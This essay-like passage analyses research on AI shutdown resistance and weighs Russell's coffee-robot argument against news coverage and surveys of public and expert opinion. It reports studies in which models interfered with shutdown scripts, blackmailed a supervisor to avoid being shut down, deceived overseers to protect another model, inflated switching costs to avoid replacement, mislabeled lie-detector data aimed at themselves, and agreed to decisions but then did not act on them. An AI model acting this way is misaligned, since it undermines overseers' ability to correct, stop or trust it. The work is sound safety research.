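Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this is much evidence that future systems will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

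1. The task in the maths test couldn't cause a catastrophe, or even any significant harm.
2. It is a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the resistance that remained after an instruction came from one model, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky.
4. DeepMind eliminated the resistance it studied by making the instructions clearer.

The first reason is the most important for arguments about human extinction, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the coffee robot, whose errand is harmless too. The second has weakened as other researchers have found resistance in different settings. The third is right about the instructed trials but not about the uninstructed ones, where o3 and GPT-5 behaved much like Grok 4. DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, so the fourth reason doesn't cover the model responsible for most of the resistance discussed in the third. Even with Palisade's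 strictest wording, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of trials.

### A robot dog with a red button

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (Palisade Research, February 2026) describes a test similar to the coffee story. A language model controlled a robot dog, using its camera, and had the task of patrolling a room with a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

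With only ten trials, a result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The physical trials therefore show that the behavior can occur in a real robot, but the simulation gives a better idea of how often it occurs in this setup.

Russell's coffee robot disables its switch before anyone reaches for it, whereas the dog reacted after someone had pressed the button. It had time to react only because the button didn't take effect until the dog's next action. The trials fit instrumental self-preservation, but they don't rule out a survival instinct, because a patrol, like the daily coffee errand, has no final delivery after which instrumental resistance should stop.

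### Blackmail, replacement and other models

Some experiments threaten the model itself, not only its task. The best known is the 2025 blackmail scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. In some samples, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Zhang and colleagues report that it blackmailed the supervisor in 55 percent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

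Lynch and colleagues also found harmful behavior when the only pressure was a threat of replacement, with no change in the company's goals. This is harder to explain as persistence at a task. It could be explained by a survival instinct, but also by imitation of fiction, since a deadline, a secret affair and a threatened employee are common elements of thrillers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Anthropic said in August 2025 it had seen no such behavior in real use of its models.

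In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Matteo Migliarini and colleagues had each model decide on a software upgrade twice, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate to replace it. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the researchers inferred bias when a model invented switching costs to avoid its own replacement but dismissed the same costs when it was the candidate. The bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better.

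This test isolates the model's own stake better than the maths test does, because the model has no half-finished task to protect. However, it shows a preference in a verdict, not an attempt to stop anything. A person arguing for their own job would probably show the same bias, and a model that had learned from human writing might reproduce it without caring whether it stayed in use.

Yujin Potter and colleagues gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. Rogelberg reports that all seven acted to protect it, in some cases by deceiving the people in charge. Resisting shutdown helps the robot in the coffee story complete its task, but here protecting the other model meant failing the task, and the model's own survival wasn't at stake. Neither Russell's argument nor an ordinary survival instinct predicts this behavior.

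The researchers suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps something like solidarity. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) describes a less dramatic possibility, that models trained not to cause harm may have come to treat deleting another AI as harm. If so, the behavior is a side effect of safety training, and making the models less attached to their tasks wouldn't remove it.

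### Results from late 2026

*SurvAIval*, a November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, provides the broadest results for recent models. Its agents prevented, delayed or tried to reverse a decision against themselves in 26 percent of nearly 7,000 episodes. The rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 61 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's rate was among the highest, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, had one of the lowest. Newer or more capable models therefore do not necessarily resist more.

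These rates don't estimate how often models resist in ordinary use. Most scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and a lack of oversight, and the simulated person stopped replying once the agent had to decide. The rates also depend on the scoring. In 43 percent of the cases counted against it, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but it is close to what Russell wants from a robot that is unsure what people prefer. If none of these cases counted against Haiku, its rate would fall from 61 to about 35 percent.

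Zhang and colleagues also compared decisions that the agent had to carry out itself with decisions that would take effect unless it interfered. The coffee robot faces the second kind, since its owner presses the switch. Agents resisted these decisions to some degree in 35 percent of episodes, mostly by objecting openly, and prevented the outcome in fewer than half of those episodes. When agents had to carry out the decision themselves, they resisted in 30 percent of episodes. In 82 percent of those, the decision was not carried out, usually because the agent agreed to it and then did not act. Failing to carry out a decision was therefore more common in these tests than blocking one, as the coffee robot does.

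Some of the evidence suggests that agents respond to what will happen to them. When they faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which their resistance prevented the outcome fell from 24 to 12 percent. In another test, agents labeled transcripts for training a lie detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21 percent of cases when the detector would monitor them, but in 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. These differences are hard to explain by persistence alone. They are compatible with a survival instinct, imitation, or an attempt to remain free to pursue other goals.

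Other results are much closer to the coffee robot. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10 percent of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54 percent. The agent stood to lose its existence in both cases, so most of the resistance in the second came from what people would lose. Backing up the notes would remove that reason to resist, just as sending a second robot for the coffee would remove the first robot's reason to avoid being switched off.

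Models also respond differently to the same change. When the outcome was restriction instead of deletion, Claude Haiku 5.5 prevented it 39 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior barely changed when the researchers lowered any of the eight pressures they studied. Earlier results on threats also conflicted. Zhang and colleagues note that a warning of permanent termination had no clear effect on rule-breaking in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), whereas another study found that a threat of deletion increased scheming in Gemini 3 Pro. Some models seem to resist for the coffee robot's reason in some tasks, but a few results suggest a reason more concerned with the model itself.

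### From the papers to the headlines

News reports on the Palisade experiments often went from saying that a model interfered with a shutdown to saying that it wanted to live. Live Science opens with the claim, attributed to Palisade, that chatbots may be developing a "survival drive". Further down, it quotes Palisade's view that the most likely cause is training that favors finishing tasks. It also links Grok 4's increase in shutdown interference from 93 to 97 percent with stricter wording, but the increase came when the instruction was in the system prompt.

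The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* begins with models "learning to fight for their survival". Two paragraphs later, it quotes the study as finding that models often report disabling the shutdown program "to complete their tasks". It then presents this as a possible sign of a survival drive, and explains that models may have learned that survival is useful for achieving their goals. This is a fair account of instrumental self-preservation, but a reader who remembers only the headline will learn the opposite, that models seek survival for its own sake.

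The most misleading version leaves out the task. Lacsina's *AI models may be developing a real-life 'survival instinct' that troubles engineers* describes a researcher who asks a model late one evening to shut itself down, after which the model quietly begins to maneuver against the instruction. Without the mathematics problems, the reader has no explanation for the resistance except a wish to survive. In DeepMind's experiment, a model with no unfinished work complied every time.

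Small changes in wording could also make a possibility read as a fact. On 26 October 2025, TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) used the qualified term "survival-like". ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025), published the same day, stated the claim as fact in its headline, although its first sentence used the phrase "could be developing".

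According to Palisade, Representative Scott Perry told a House hearing that the AI had sometimes chosen to "further its goals as opposed to the goals" of its programmers. He didn't mention survival, so his account was more accurate than most of the headlines, but he was wrong to describe the goals as the AI's own. People had given the models both the mathematics problems and, in many trials, the instruction to stop, and the models put solving the problems ahead of stopping.

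Researchers, as well as journalists, invited the misunderstanding. Palisade listed a survival drive among the possible explanations, so reporters had some basis for mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues use "self-preservation" for any behavior that keeps an agent running, including behavior that protects a clinic's notes. They define the term carefully, but many people who see "self-preservation in 26 percent of episodes" won't read the definition. By contrast, Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, labels a small model's answers KEEP and STOP, and states that the labels don't imply a motive or a desire for self-preservation.

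In November 2026, Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) still introduced the subject with HAL, recalling that an astronaut had managed to shut it down and warning that today's models might be harder to stop. The maths test can't settle whether they are, because it measured whether a model interfered with one shutdown mechanism in an isolated environment, not whether it could prevent determined people from switching it off.

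Ukranews gave a much better account. Its opening paragraph explains that the models avoided shutdown because of a desire to complete the task, not a "desire to survive", and it correctly links the 97 percent figure to the system prompt. Its headline is alarming enough to attract readers but still includes the words "to complete tasks".

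## How listeners and viewers have taken the examples

A search for experiments on arguments about AI risk found none that used the coffee robot or the stop button. The experiments it did find measured how worried people were, which doesn't show whether they have given up the unplug objection or come to believe that machines have a survival instinct. Audience figures don't show this either, since the view count for Russell's TED talk includes viewers who understood it as well as any who came away picturing a frightened robot.

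### What AI researchers think of the argument

Vael Gates came closest to testing the coffee argument, though with a different example, in interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates asked what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous. In one sample exchange, an AI acting as chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves information out of the memo they read before approving its work. Gates added that the example didn't assume the AI had a survival function.

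Of the 91 researchers who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point. At least 15 called it both valid and invalid in one conversation. The two most common reasons for rejecting it were that nobody would design the machine's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would be watching the machine. These are close to LeCun's objections about safeguards. The idea that machines lack a survival instinct wasn't one of the top two reasons, perhaps because Gates had ruled it out in advance. Testing that explanation would require giving the argument to another group without his clarification.

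Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, took common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed. About one in ten of those invited by email took part. Only 21 percent said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or a fair amount, while 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term, which doesn't match the detailed results.

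Field reports that 35 percent of respondents agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field's percentages for the term "instrumental convergence" concern a different belief. Of those who knew that term, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the others.

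Neither comparison shows that learning a concept changes anyone's mind, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. A few safety researchers could also account for much of the difference in answers about turning AIs off. About 26 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", and the 15 percent of them who agreed with the statement amount to four people. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, whose average agreement was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25 percent. The gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 16, which could easily be chance in a group that small.

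In the survey, 51 percent of experts agreed that "self-preservation and control drives" will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but that figure doesn't measure how many believe in a survival instinct. Someone who accepts Russell's argument might agree because such a machine would protect itself, or disagree because "drive" suggests that it wants to live.

Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including a passage by Russell that summarizes concerns about alignment. Participants rated it the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Field doesn't mention coffee when describing Russell's passage.

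### What the public says about switching AI off

Few members of the public seem to object, unprompted, that an AI could just be unplugged. In the survey behind Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 342 of 1,101 Americans rejected the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Asked to explain, 36 percent said other problems mattered more. Only 8.8 percent, or about 30 people, said AI would remain under human control. Most of the examples Rethink Priorities quotes from this group are about programming or regulation, though one person asked why the computer "cannot just be shut off".

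Another 5 percent said AI wasn't capable of causing harm, often because it lacked sentience or emotions. One thought AI would have no reason to take over because it doesn't feel anything, which fits the misreading that a machine without feelings has no reason to resist being switched off. But this group was only about 17 people, and nobody had told them about the coffee robot first.

These answers may differ from the 35 percent agreement among Field's experts partly because the questions were asked differently. People explaining their own view tend to mention whatever comes to mind first, while a survey statement lets them endorse an idea they wouldn't have thought of. The two samples also differ too much for a direct comparison. A study of the coffee story should probably use both kinds of question.

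In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off-switch. This result is little evidence of whether they think an off-switch would work, because people who trust off-switches and people who fear that a machine would disable one could both agree. The question also came without a counterargument. When the institute asked people to choose between oversight and a lighter approach, 62 to 78 percent chose oversight.

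### Whether hearing an argument changes minds

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the most useful experiment for anyone planning to test the coffee story, though it is also one of the roughest. Researchers asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, showed them an argument, and asked again. They ran four polls with about 570 people in total, using ten arguments for AI risk and a control text about AI's contribution to music production, presented in the same way.

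In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. People rated the text about music the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did worse than most at raising their estimates. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is unreliable, but the music result is a good reason not to take someone's finding an argument compelling as a sign that they understood it.

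The polls' format affected people's estimates at least as much as the arguments did. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People also gave lower estimates when choosing from buttons, perhaps because buttons for very low ranges made such answers seem more acceptable.

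A longer event had a larger effect on a very different audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who had co-written the 2015 paper on corrigibility. The event lasted about an hour, including the talk, a moderated conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

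| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This suggests that an explanation has the most effect on newcomers, who are also the intended audience for the coffee robot example. But the study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped write the study. People may also have felt they were supposed to give a higher number the second time.

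Kestin and Soares didn't ask why people thought AI was dangerous, which is a bigger problem for the coffee story. Someone who had learned about instrumental goals and someone who had imagined a machine that was afraid to die could have given the same answers. Confidence rose most among those with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so any of them who had acquired a misconception may have left more certain of it.

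Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces much larger effects. In the pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material. In AI Impacts' main poll, which compared answers from before and after reading, only 20 percent raised their estimates. The material and participants differed, but people can also easily report more concern out of politeness or because the question suggests it. The 79 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that three minutes of explanation changes what people believe.

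*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) raises a different objection to this kind of outreach, that talking directly about the most severe risks is unlikely to build a public movement demanding action on AI. Even if that is right, it doesn't count against the coffee robot as an explanation. A story can explain an argument well without prompting anyone to take political action, and a misleading story about a machine that wants to live might prompt more people to act.

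### Individual reactions

Online commenters aren't a representative sample of the audience, but their comments show some of the ways viewers understand the examples. One blogger retold the stop-button problem with a machine that boils a kettle. The blogger was surprised that the problem was so hard, but correctly described the machine's incentives to block the switch and to press it, without attributing to it any wish to live.

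On an electronics forum, a commenter who had stopped watching the video partway through asked why a tea robot would know about its button. This is a fair question about one of the premises, and the video answers it. The same commenter thought an AI would protect the button if it believed itself more intelligent than people. This misreads the robot's motive as something like pride rather than its task of getting tea, a different mistake from attributing a survival instinct to it.

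Another comment in the thread dismissed the idea that an AI would "somehow stumble upon the concept of its own mortality". Someone else had already corrected this misreading, explaining that the discussion was about machines with "some function to maximize", not about feelings or sentience.

A reader of the Astral Codex Ten post on Russell's proposal defended a version of the unplug objection, arguing that an AI is either effectively omnipotent, so no clever design can control it, or it has an ordinary off-switch, "just a button that turns it off when a human pushes it". Another reader replied that some intelligences fall in between, including people, who can be stopped but may put up a fight. The first reader's objection was about how powerful an AI would be, so a better explanation of the robot's motive probably wouldn't have answered it.

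Sourbut had a better reception from officials at Britain's foreign ministry. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he writes that they were "very receptive" to his answer and worked out some of the remaining points themselves. He was glad the conversation had dealt more with practical obstacles to shutdown than with a machine's motives, which he called "really a separate question". His account is encouraging about that approach, but it is his own report of one meeting and doesn't show how officials would have reacted to the coffee robot.

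### An experiment that would separate the two effects

To find out what the coffee story does, researchers could randomly assign about 2,000 adults to six groups. Each person would read one of three short texts about a coffee robot:

- Russell's version, including the line about being dead.
- The reworded version, which leaves out death and fear.
- A control text of the same length about how the robot finds the café.

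Half of each text's readers would then read a practical account of why AI systems can be hard to stop, with reasons such as backup power and copies in other buildings, and the other half would read something unrelated. Comparing the first two texts would show whether the wording matters, and comparing the two halves would show whether the unplug objection needs a separate answer.

Everyone would then consider a company whose most capable AI system had started doing something harmful. They would estimate how likely it is that the system would have a reason to resist shutdown, that the company could stop it, that staff would notice in time, and that staff would decide to act. These questions match the four claims in the unplug objection. Participants would also rate Field's statement about turning off AIs, allowing a rough comparison with the experts.

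To find out whether people believe the robot has a survival instinct, the researchers would turn the three tests into questions. They would ask what the robot would do once it had delivered the coffee, when an equally good robot could take over, and when the coffee machine needed its outlet. They would then ask similar questions about a different machine, such as a robot mowing a lawn, to see whether people applied the same idea outside the story.

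These questions could teach participants the difference between the two motives, so the researchers should first ask them to explain in their own words what the robot would do about its switch and why. People who don't know which text each participant read should classify the answers. The researchers should also use the same answer format for everyone, given what AI Impacts found about buttons.

With about 330 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 35 to 25 percent in agreement with Field's statement. The two outcomes could combine in four ways:

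| Change compared with the control text | No increase in belief in a survival instinct | Increased belief in a survival instinct |
|---|---|---|
| Less support for the unplug objection | The story persuades people without giving them the wrong motive | The story persuades people but also misleads them |
| No change in support for the unplug objection | The story may explain the incentive, but doesn't change views about stopping AI | The story misleads people without changing views about stopping AI |

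Less support for the unplug objection wouldn't necessarily be a success. If readers of Russell's version became much more pessimistic about the company's chances of stopping the system, the story wouldn't support that conclusion. The practical account should change readers' answers about stopping the system, noticing in time and deciding to act, but not their beliefs about the machine's motive.

The researchers could ask the same people to retell the story a month later. By then, people might have forgotten the reworded version, even if it had produced better answers at first. They might also remember Russell's joke but no longer know why the robot disabled its switch.
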